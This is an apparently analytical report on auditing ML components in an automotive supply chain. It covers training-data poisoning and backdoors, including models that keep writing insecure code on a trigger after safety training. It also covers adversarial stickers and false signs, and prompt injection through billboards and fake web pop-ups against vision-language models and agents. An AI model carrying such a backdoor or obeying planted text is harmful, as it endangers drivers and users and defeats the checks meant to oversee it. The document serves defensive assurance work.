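With the specially chosen trigger, training on mathematics and programming alone weakened the backdoor, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on its original task, judging whether film reviews were positive, to about 81%. Adding clean examples of that task raised the accuracy to about 88% but completely restored the backdoor. Engineers often mix old examples into new training data to keep a model accurate on earlier tasks. If the camera supplier does this with road signs, it may preserve a backdoor too, although an image classifier could behave differently from a language model.

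Ordinary accuracy tests showed little sign of the backdoors. After training on news articles, the model with the length trigger classified 91.55% of them correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had a backdoor. Robots with the INFUSE backdoor completed 95.0% of their normal tasks, compared with 96.4% for robots with standard models.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write insecure code when the input contained a trigger. The backdoor remained active after further training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

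Compressing the model to fewer bits can also itself trigger a backdoor, according to research cited by Smith and Ingram. A tester who examined only the full-size model could miss the harmful behaviour, so the camera supplier should test the 8-bit version that goes into the car. If the supplier's risk assessment relies on fine-tuning to remove backdoors, an auditor should ask for measurements on that version and for the triggers the supplier tried.

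### Questionnaires, contracts and certificates

The camera supplier's auditor checks how the supplier chose the company that sold it the pictures and what it did about the risks, but does not audit the seller. The supplier will often have started with a questionnaire. A seller can easily answer yes to a question such as "Do you protect your data against tampering?", so it is better to ask which company labelled the pictures, when the seller first computed their hashes, and how many labels its reviewers corrected in the last batch. The auditor can then pick a few completed questionnaires and check whether anyone called the seller about a worrying answer.

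A contract can turn the answers into obligations. It might require the seller to name its subcontractors, deliver a signed list of hashes, report tampering within three days and let the camera supplier inspect the labelling records. SLSA suggests that buyers write its requirements into contracts or ask for certification by a trusted third-party auditor. These terms protect the buyer better if the buyer uses them, so the auditor might ask when anyone last inspected the labelling records. A contract may also let the camera supplier claim damages, but only after it has discovered the poisoning.

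The publisher of a free model usually has no such contract with the people who download it and little reason to fill in their questionnaires. The camera supplier must then rely mainly on its own checks, including the evaluations that ETSI's standard requires developers to repeat on released models they intend to use.

A certificate from a paid supplier can save both the supplier and its customers time. If the data seller has 200 customers, it cannot reasonably receive 200 teams of auditors every year. But the camera supplier should still check the certificate's status, scope and statement of applicability, just as the car maker should check those of the camera supplier's own certificate. If the camera supplier files the certificate without checking it, its auditor can question whether this is adequate supplier management. The auditor may have trouble recording a nonconformity, though, if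 the camera supplier's procedure requires only a valid certificate and the company has accepted this in its risk assessment.

### A gap in a chain of valid certificates

Suppose the data seller's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers "operation of the customer download platform". The seller sends its pictures to an annotation firm, which has no certificate and is outside the scope. An employee there adds yellow squares to 250 pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". When the batch comes back, the seller computes the hashes, signs the list of hashes and puts the pictures on its platform. The seller's auditors examine the platform and find no problems with it.

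The camera supplier's certificate covers its training team. The supplier's procedure requires sellers of training data to hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and a purchasing clerk files the seller's certificate. The auditor selects this purchase, finds the certificate and confirms that the clerk followed the procedure. The training team verifies the signature on the pictures, fine-tunes the model and lists the dataset correctly in its bill of materials, but the resulting classifier has a backdoor.

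The car maker asks the camera supplier for evidence of its security and receives a certificate whose scope includes the training of image classifiers. This looks much better than the earlier certificate, which covered the customer portal. The car maker adds the new certificate to the evidence for its own CSMS, and the approval authority may accept it as a sign that the car maker manages its suppliers. The authority has no particular reason to ask for the data seller's certificate, but the only sign of the gap in any of the certificates is the phrase "customer download platform" on that one.

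Every certificate in this chain is valid, and every auditor may have done the work that the rules require. The gap goes unnoticed because each company checks that the one before it has a certificate, but nobody checks that the certificates together cover all the work on the pictures. A gap is more likely in a longer chain. If each of four companies independently has an 80% chance of including the relevant work in its certificate's scope, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

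The camera supplier could close this gap by requiring a certificate that covers labelling, wherever it takes place. Either the annotation firm would then have to get certified, or the seller would have to include the firm's work in the scope of its own certificate. In both cases, an auditor could check the labelling controls described earlier, which would make it harder for the employee to tamper with the labels.

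## Adversarial inputs and how robustness is tested

Good labelling controls do not stop an attacker who changes what the camera sees instead of the training data. Such an attacker needs no access to any company in the supply chain. The car maker might therefore require the camera supplier to "test the classifier's robustness", but the supplier could satisfy that contract either by adding a little random noise to ten pictures or by spending a month trying to fool the classifier with painted signs.

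### What the requirement has to state

Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone changes the input. A robustness test needs a limit on the permitted changes, because some changes alter what the right answer is. For example, if an attacker replaces a stop sign with a speed-limit sign, the classifier should report a speed-limit sign.

For digital pictures, researchers often let the attacker change every colour value slightly. These values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows each of the classifier's 3,072 input values to rise or fall by up to four steps, which a person would hardly notice. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

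The requirement must also state what the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who know the model's parameters, attackers who see only its score for each possible answer, and attackers who see only the final answer. Someone who buys the camera and extracts the classifier file moves from the last group to the first. The attacker's effort, measured for example in attempts or hours of computing, also matters.

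The same test can give different robustness figures depending on the metric. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust classifier for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 is right on 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones. Its error rate under attack is about 25%. But it gets 6.4% of the pictures wrong without any attack, so the attack causes errors on only about 20% of those it would otherwise get right. A supplier that can choose between these figures will probably report the 20%.

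Finally, somebody has to set the acceptable error, because the laws on AI do not give a number.

### A template proposed for SESIP

SESIP (Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms) is a scheme for evaluating connected devices and their parts. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, Wallace Ruiz proposes a template for applying it to learned components. Ruiz works for DEKRA, a testing company that could earn money from such evaluations. The template, which is not an existing SESIP requirement, would require that a stated attack pattern within a stated boundary cause no more than a stated prediction error.

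The camera supplier might fill in the template to require that the classifier mislabel no more than 200 of 2,000 daylight photographs of stop signs (10%) when attacked with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attack programs. AutoAttack would have full access to the classifier's parameters and could change no pixel value by more than 4/255. The 10% limit is invented for illustration. Two laboratories running this test should get almost the same result. The template has no blank for the photographs, so the supplier had to add that detail itself. Without it, the supplier could have tested only sharp close-ups.

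The proposal calls for harder attacks at higher SESIP levels. Level 2 uses random changes or publicly available tools, and level 3 uses state-of-the-art attacks designed for the product's field. Levels 4 and 5 require formal or semi-formal arguments for robustness.

Random changes are a much weaker test than deliberate ones. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the input's 3,072 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights are all the same size but some are negative. An attacker who knows the weights can change every number in the harmful direction, so the 3,072 small effects add up. If the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only about √3072, or 55, times a single effect. The deliberate attack is therefore about 55 times as strong, even though both change each number by the same amount. Real classifiers are more complicated but have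 a similar weakness.

Even with AutoAttack, the filled-in requirement leaves out many kinds of input. A sticker changes some pixel values by far more than 4/255, and so does the yellow square that triggers the backdoor. The photographs include no signs at night or in fog. The test also can't reveal whether the classifier mistakes a billboard for a stop sign, because every photograph is of a real stop sign. The supplier could write further requirements for stickers, false signs and bad weather, but each would cover only the changes specified in it.

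Wallace Ruiz acknowledges that SESIP would need a catalogue of attack methods for AI, requirements for adversarial testing and retraining, and possibly new rules for model updates. Until the catalogue exists, two laboratories could test the same classifier at level 3 with different attacks and reach different verdicts.

### Current results for image classifiers

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which a program attacks the classifier during training and adds the altered pictures to the training data with their correct labels. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks classifiers by how they perform against AutoAttack. The table combines an ordinary classifier from RobustBench's 2020 list with newer results from Bunzel and from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. ImageNet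 is a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object.

| Classifier | Permitted change | Right on unaltered pictures | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 robust classifiers | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 robust classifiers | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% |
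| ImageNet, best of four that Reznik and colleagues tested | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Adversarial training clearly helps against attacks, but it makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. The robust ImageNet classifiers in Bunzel's comparison were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than ordinary ones with the same architecture. The camera supplier might have to accept more mistakes on ordinary signs in return for fewer under attack. The table does not show whether the supplier's classifier could meet the 10% limit, because telling four labels apart is easier than telling ImageNet's 1,000 apart.

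Robust classifiers can also disagree with people about pictures outside the tested boundary. Reznik and colleagues used a program to adjust an image generator's settings until two robust classifiers confidently gave the same picture different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time, whereas the majority view of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The classifiers' figure is low partly because two classifiers that disagree cannot both match the same person. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A good score at 4/255 is therefore weak evidence of good performance on other kinds of unusual pictures.

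### Stickers and false signs

A test with physical objects has to specify more conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patterned edges on traffic signs printed on A4 paper, which made them much smaller than real signs, and found that the attack succeeded less often as the camera moved away. A supplier could therefore lower the attack's reported success rate just by photographing the signs from further away. To prevent this, the supplier should state the distance, angle, lighting and size of the sign, and how much of the sign the attacker may cover.

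An attacker does not always need a computed pattern. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) found that a plain black or white sticker in the right place could make a classifier mislabel a sign with up to 90% confidence. The researchers used Street View pictures of real signs, so they did not test whether the attack would keep working as a car drove past a sign.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful attack on a commercial car system using adversarial traffic signs. Later work suggests that results vary a lot between cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), known attacks worked every time against one function of certain commercial systems, but overall success was much lower than expected, possibly because many systems store the locations of signs they have detected. A sticker that briefly hides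 a sign may therefore not change what the car reports.

A false sign is a different problem, because the attack succeeds if the car recognizes the sign just once. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove commercial cars past their false signs ten times in each test. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of the runs. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, and the researchers made sure the sign was no longer in the car's memory before each run. The camera supplier's requirement for stop signs would not cover this attack, so the supplier should set separate limits for signs the classifier misses and signs it reports where there are none.

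### Instructions hidden in text

The classifier outputs one of four labels and cannot follow written instructions. If the supplier replaces it with a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, prompt injection becomes possible. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers told such a model to drive ahead and showed it a street scene with a billboard that read "TURN RIGHT", and the model chose to turn right. In another scene, it drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign.

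A model told to ignore all text in the street, as a defence against the billboard, would also have to ignore the "Road Closed" sign. The model has to work out which texts have authority over the driver, which is hard to specify. The danger extends beyond edited pictures. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate above 80% with printed text and a small ground vehicle, even when the distance, lighting and angle varied.

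Web agents click and type on websites for a user. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested them by adding pop-ups to copies of ten websites. A typical pop-up asked the agent to sign in again because its session had expired, but the button led to a page the attacker controlled. Without a defence, an agent that could read both the screen and a list of the page's buttons and fields carried out the attacker's final step, such as typing into the false sign-in form, in 89.3% of runs.

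The choice of metric matters here as well, because a vendor could truthfully report any of three figures for the same defence. With a defence called SnapGuard, an agent that saw only the screen reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that had one, but clicked or typed on it in none of them (0%). Across all runs, the attack still succeeded 24.3% of the time, because some buttons downloaded a file directly.

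### Attackers who adapt to the defence

All these figures depend on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. Developers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence first. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a description of each defence's inputs and rules, but not its parameters, and allowed up to ten attempts per page. For the agent that could also read the list of buttons and fields, the attacker's success rate against SnapGuard rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. Plain borders in the screenshots, rather than the attack itself, had triggered most of SnapGuard's alarms, so the attacker could avoid many of them by changing the page's appearance.

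The adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over all the defences. Adaptation explains only part of this figure, because most of the defences had hardly worked against the fixed attack either. The agents ran on a fairly small open model. Pages designed to attack that model also worked on two other open models, but the results may not apply to the largest commercial agents.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its rules. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and a similar one, but adaptive attacks succeeded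 more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a necessary step towards the user's request, so repeating the request did not help.

The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. The camera supplier could reasonably object that an attacker who uses a sticker does not have a computing cluster. It may test against a weaker attacker, but it should state the limit it assumes on the attacker's effort and consider that one person with a cluster can publish a pattern for others to print.

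Many programs that attack image classifiers use gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss. A defence can make the gradients useless without removing the weakness, so one attack fails although another would succeed. In RobustBench's 2020 list, a classifier with one published defence was right on 91% of unaltered pictures and none of the attacked ones. According to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

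Certification bodies would probably prefer fixed tests because different laboratories can repeat them. RobustBench uses a fixed set of attacks because adaptive tests are slow and "cannot be standardized". To make the fixed set more reliable, it limits the kinds of defence it accepts. A scheme such as SESIP could require both a fixed test for comparing products and a set number of days in which specialists try to break the particular defence. The second result would depend on the specialists, as in any penetration test.

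A developer can also adapt the defence to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on their attack pages, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 0%, but the share of harmless pop-ups that raised an alarm rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. They seem to have tested the new detector only against attack pages that had not been adapted to it, so an attacker who did adapt might succeed again.

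### Randomized smoothing

Attack tests can show only that particular attacks failed. Randomized smoothing can prove that no attack within a certain distance will succeed, though the proof covers a narrow range of changes. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the most common label stays the same for any change to the picture with an ℓ2 size below

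R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

R is the radius. σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). *p*_A is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal random number falls below Φ⁻¹(*p*) with probability *p*. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Nobody can calculate *p*_A and *p*_B exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates a lower bound for *p*_A and an upper bound for *p*_B.

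Suppose the camera supplier uses σ = 0.25 and classifies 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph, of which 9,100 come out as "stop sign". It can then be 99.9% confident that *p*_A is at least 0.90. All the other labels together have a probability of at most 0.10, so it uses this figure for *p*_B. The radius is

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

The attacker could change one number by 81 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, 100 numbers by 8 steps each, or all 3,072 numbers by about 1.5 steps each, without changing the smoothed answer.

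This is not enough for the limit of 4/255 in the filled-in template, because changing every number by four steps gives an ℓ2 size of 0.87. To reach that radius with the same noise, the classifier would have to label about 99.975% of noisy copies "stop sign", and 10,000 copies would be too few to establish this even if it labelled them all correctly. With σ = 0.5, about 96% would be enough, but stronger noise hides more of the sign. When Cohen and colleagues doubled σ to 0.5 on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% to 57%.

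Guarantees with a larger radius also cover fewer pictures. In the same experiments, 49% of pictures had a correct answer guaranteed up to a radius of 0.5, but only 12% up to a radius of 3. Methods have improved since 2019, but coverage still falls as the radius grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The best of them guaranteed a correct answer for 69.8% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3.

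Computing time is another difficulty. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to calculate the guarantee for one ImageNet picture, though the 2026 method is almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing. An answer without a guarantee took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres. But the program gave no answer for 12% of pictures because no label had a clear enough lead. An attacker can make this happen more often with a change slightly smaller than the radius, and that may be enough to make the car miss a stop sign.

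The guarantee also has a chance of being wrong, at most 0.1% per picture in these experiments. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a rival method without this uncertainty, calls even this rate unsuitable for security-critical uses. That seems too strict for the camera, whose ordinary mistakes would be far more common.

More importantly, the radius does not cover most of the attacks that worry the car maker. A 4-by-4-pixel sticker that changes the pixels' 48 numbers by half the scale has an ℓ2 size of about 3.5, more than ten times the radius in the example. Darkening the whole picture by 5% of the scale gives 2.8. Turning or shifting the picture slightly can also change many numbers a lot. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists separate versions of smoothing for rotations, shifts and changes to a few pixels, each with its own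 guarantee. The radius does not cover poisoned training data either, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives another guarantee for changed training labels. The radius can also apply to a wrong answer, as can the guarantee for a vote among separately trained classifiers.

### What a process auditor can check

An auditor does not need to attack the classifier to check how the supplier tests its robustness. The supplier should have a document that lists the attacks it tests, the limits it chose and its reasons for leaving out other attacks. If the supplier tests pixel changes of up to 4/255 but not stickers placed on objects, the auditor can ask whether this matches the risk assessment and whether the people who chose the tests knew how the defence works.

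To confirm that the supplier ran the tests, the auditor needs records of the attack program and its settings, the number of attempts, the photographs and the hash of the classifier. If this hash differs from that of the classifier in the car, the supplier tested a different version from the one it shipped. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Union, recommends assessing security and robustness throughout a component's life, so the auditor can look for a new test after each retraining.

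The records should also show who reviewed the results and what the supplier did about them. If test attacks made the classifier mislabel 38% of stop signs, the auditor would expect to find a decision to retrain it, check its output against a map, or accept the risk.

The auditor should then find out whether anything obliges the supplier to meet a threshold. If the supplier's release procedure sets a limit of 10% and the supplier released the classifier at 38%, he can record a nonconformity. If the procedure requires only a manager's review, he probably cannot, because the manager may accept 38%. The supplier could also raise its own limit to 40% the week before release, as long as the right person approved the change. A limit in the car maker's contract would be harder to change, because the car maker would have to agree.

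## Whether evidence about process supports a claim about the model

Suppose the camera supplier keeps its 10% limit, repeats its attack tests after every retraining, and passes an audit of its training team without a nonconformity. The car maker would like to conclude that the classifier is acceptably secure. The audit report does not go that far, and the conclusion needs four premises:

- The supplier followed its process.
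- Following the process removes a known share of a certain class of defects.
- A specification settles what counts as a defect.
- No adversary picks out the defects that remain.

Ordinary software can come fairly close to meeting them. Suppose programs like the one that loads the classifier file typically start with 40 places where an over-long input would overwrite memory, and the supplier's reviews and tools find 95% of them. About two will remain. The car maker may reasonably accept the risk if only chance decides whether a driver ever runs into them, but an attacker needs only one.

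### Whether the supplier followed its process

Auditors examine this premise directly, and it holds about as well for a learned component as for ordinary software. An auditor can check who approved a change to the training pictures, just as they can for a change to source code. The limits described earlier, such as sampling and the theft of approvers' accounts, apply to both.

Defenders of process audits can add that access control and logging, unlike the classifier, can be specified completely. If only five named accounts may change the training pictures, the system should accept changes from those accounts and refuse all others. A company with 300 accounts can test every one. Passing results, together with logs that nobody can alter, support a definite claim about the classifier's history, namely that no other account changed its training pictures after a certain date. This rules out poisoning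 through the other accounts after that date, but not mislabelled pictures that arrived earlier or came from one of the five.

A supplier can also follow a process without doing it well. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the auditor's verdict on each ISO/IEC 42001 requirement and adds a rating of the practice behind it, based for example on whether anyone monitors and improves it. The researchers tried the method on an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. Of the audit entries, 89.9% conformed, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries reached the category for high assurance. Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the researchers made up the data, these figures don't measure how real companies perform, but they illustrate how little a car maker may learn about the strength of a practice from a "conforms"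 in an audit report.

### What share of the defects the process removes

For ordinary software, a supplier can try to measure the share of faults its reviewers find by planting, say, 100 known faults in a program and counting how many they catch. Turning such figures into a failure rate is much harder. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the defect-detection rate, because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini's research agenda, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, called for "some rigour" in the use of process evidence.

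The obvious alternative is to test the finished component. If *n* random tests all succeed, the failure rate *p* might still be fairly high and the tester lucky. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such luck would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 10,000 tests, *p* is about 0.03%. At this failure rate, a camera that classifies ten pictures a second would make a mistake every five or six minutes on average.

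Life-critical systems need far lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

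Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers find and fix its bugs. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the target for the ten-hour mission requires a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. According to the model, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. These models suit a learned component even less well, because a programmer can often fix one bug without changing the rest of the program, but retraining a classifier to correct its answers on snowy signs may change its answers on clean ones.

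A system that receives only one input a day is an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that it would need 1.3 years of testing if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) also argues, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The camera handles too many pictures to be such a case. Somebody must also decide whether each test answer is right, which Butler and Finelli warn can take much longer than running the program. For the classifier, that means paying annotators to label the test pictures and sometimes settling disagreements about the labels.

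Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that rigorous demonstrations are "not usually supplied" for software in the most critical roles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a related argument that failure-free operation in the past gives only about a 50–50 chance of the same again. To see why, suppose that a tester initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* successes, the chance of *n* more is

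(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1)

This is very close to one half for any large *n*. A million hours of test driving without a failure would therefore, alone, give a car maker little reason to promise another million failure-free hours.

### The defence from aviation's record

Airliners nevertheless have a very good safety record, although nobody could have tested their software to such levels beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss how process standards could help explain this. On their account, evidence of a careful process gives confidence that the software has no faults at all. Conservative Bayesian inference then combines that confidence with a record of failure-free operation, making the most pessimistic assumption about anything the evidence doesn't settle.

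Suppose *q* is the probability that the software has no faults, judged from how engineers developed it. If it does have faults, let *x* be its unknown chance of getting through a period of a given length without failing. The chance that it gets through one such period is *q* + (1 − *q*)*x*, and the chance that it gets through two is *q* + (1 − *q*)*x*². After one good period, the chance of a second is therefore

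(*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*²) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*)

The most pessimistic value of *x* is √*q*/(1 + √*q*), which makes the chance equal to

2√*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If *q*, the probability that the software is faultless, is 0.9, the chance of a second failure-free period is at least 97%. If *q* is 0.5, it is at least 83%. The process only has to make faultless software likely, not prove a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. An airline that begins with a few aircraft can build up failure-free hours before the whole fleet depends on the software.

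This is a serious defence of process standards, but it depends on *q*, which comes from expert judgement. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) examines how to validate such judgements. Aviation's record also reflects trained pilots, backup equipment and accident investigations, so it does not isolate the effect of the software process. Even a long record supports only a limited claim about reliability. If 1,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year for ten years without a software failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

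The defence transfers poorly to the classifier. Bezombes and colleagues noted that no machine-learning system achieves both perfect precision and perfect recall, so *q*, the probability that the classifier never errs, is practically zero. The formula then provides no guarantee, however careful the supplier was. Retraining also produces a new classifier each month, and the old one's failure-free driving hours are at best indirect evidence about the new one.

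The car maker could apply the reasoning to a narrower fault, such as a backdoor. Strict controls on the training data might justify a 90% probability that nobody planted one. But a year of good driving would not raise that probability to 97%, because the calculation assumes that a faulty component is equally likely to fail in each period. A component with a backdoor may work correctly for a year, then fail at the first junction where the attacker puts up a yellow square.

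### Whether a specification settles what counts as a defect

Butler and Finelli write that software is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". But ordinary specifications have gaps too. Surve and colleagues describe an October 2023 accident in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still beneath it. It had lost track of the pedestrian's position, but nobody had anticipated the condition its control logic had to handle either.

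After such an accident, engineers can add a rule to a conventional program that forbids the manoeuvre when a person may be under the car, and check that the program obeys it. The supplier of a machine-learning classifier can add pictures of unusual signs to the training set, but this gives the classifier more examples rather than a rule. Bloomfield and Rushby identify this lack of specifications as a difficulty for machine learning.

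Some common measures of software testing are also uninformative for machine-learning models. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. In an ordinary program, low coverage shows that some code is untested. An image classifier typically applies the same multiplications to every picture, so a single picture of a stop sign can run nearly every line, and the supplier could truthfully report almost complete coverage after testing only that picture.

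Another difficulty is underspecification, in which the training data and the usual tests do not determine a single model. Suppose every stop sign in the supplier's data is both red and eight-sided. The supplier trains two classifiers with the same pictures and code but different random starting parameters. Classifier A relies mainly on shape, and classifier B on colour. Both are right on 99% of the ordinary test pictures, but on 100 pictures of signs that the sun has faded to pale pink, A is right on 95 and B on 40.

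The audit records for classifiers A and B would be identical except for the random numbers and the hashes of the finished files, so an auditor who found the process acceptable for A would have to find it acceptable for B. In ordinary software, two builds from the same source code and tools should behave the same way, so evidence about how one was made is also relevant to the other. For classifiers, the evidence supports a claim about the group of models the process might produce, and those models may differ a good deal in how they classify faded signs.

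The supplier can respond by adding faded signs to its tests and releasing only classifiers that pass. A component without a full specification can still have exact partial ones. For example, the camera's output must always be one of four labels, which engineers can prove from the code, and it must arrive within, say, 50 milliseconds, which they can measure. A picture from a covered lens should produce "no sign". Guarantees from voting and randomized smoothing are also partial properties, each for a stated picture and a stated amount of change. An audit can confirm that the supplier wrote down such properties, tested them and acted on the results. This process evidence supports a claim about the model, but only for the listed properties.

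The supplier can lengthen the list by designing its process specifically for machine learning, instead of borrowing one from conventional programming. This is called learning assurance. For example, the supplier could define four kinds of light, five ranges of distance and three kinds of weather, and require 200 separate test pictures for each of the 60 combinations. If the classifier made no mistakes on the 200 pictures of distant signs in rain at dusk, the supplier could be 95% confident that the classifier's error rate in those conditions was below about 1.5%. That limit is higher than the 0.03% from 10,000 mixed pictures, but testing each combination separately can reveal a weakness that an overall average would hide.

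Even this leaves out many conditions. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal from the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) note that usually no formal theory guarantees a model's behaviour.

### Whether an adversary picks out the remaining defects

The limit of 0.03% applies to pictures like those in the test. Ten thousand random tests without a failure show that the classifier is unlikely to get such a picture wrong, but not that it gets every picture right. An attacker who knows one picture that the classifier gets wrong, and can put it in front of the camera, will make the classifier fail every time.

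Suppose one in a million ordinary photographs of a stop sign happens to include a small yellow square on the sign. A random test of 10,000 such photographs has a 1% chance of including one with the square, and the supplier would need about three million for a 95% chance. If the test includes none, a classifier with the backdoor will get the same score as one without it. Both can fail on well under 0.03% of ordinary photographs, but the classifier with the backdoor fails on the attacker's picture and the other may not.

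In conventional programs, too, random test inputs seldom include the exact sequence of bytes that exploits a memory error, so security engineers also read the code or choose a programming language that prevents this class of error. They have fewer ways to inspect a learned component.

### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

Cryptographers have shown that inspection cannot detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

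Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier answers normally. If the attacker inserts one, they can choose the output.

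An inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Modern cryptography depends on this assumption, although nobody has proved it. An inspector with access to the parameters might notice the signature check, because this construction is not designed to hide it, but still could not feasibly find an input that triggers it.

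Their other constructions hide the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the parameters and the training data. They apply to two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, a set of numbers computed between input and output. In one kind, random Fourier features, the trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and fits only the output layer to the data. The attacker follows this algorithm on the correct data, but draws the weights from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require efficiently solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and base new encryption methods on them. For the second kind of network, the proof instead assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data.

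Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker who does the training can plant certain backdoors that no efficient method will detect. Their summary, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is broader than the theorems, which do not show that every backdoor escapes detection. Researchers easily detected some poisoned data in earlier experiments. The result for inspectors with full access, which the paper presents as a proof of concept, does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way, by adjusting all the weights.

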